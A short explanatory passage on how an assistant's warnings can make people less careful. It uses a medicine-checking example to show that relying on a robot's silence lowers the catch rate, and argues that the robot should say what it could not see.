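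An assistant that gives warnings can also make people less careful. Suppose someone who checks their own medicine catches 90 per cent of mistakes, and a robot catches 80 per cent. If both check and their errors are independent, they catch 98 per cent. But if the person takes the robot's silence to mean there is no mistake and stops checking, the rate falls to 80 per cent, which is worse than the person did alone. The robot should therefore make clear what it couldn't see, for instance by telling the person that it wasn't in the room when they took their morning pills.
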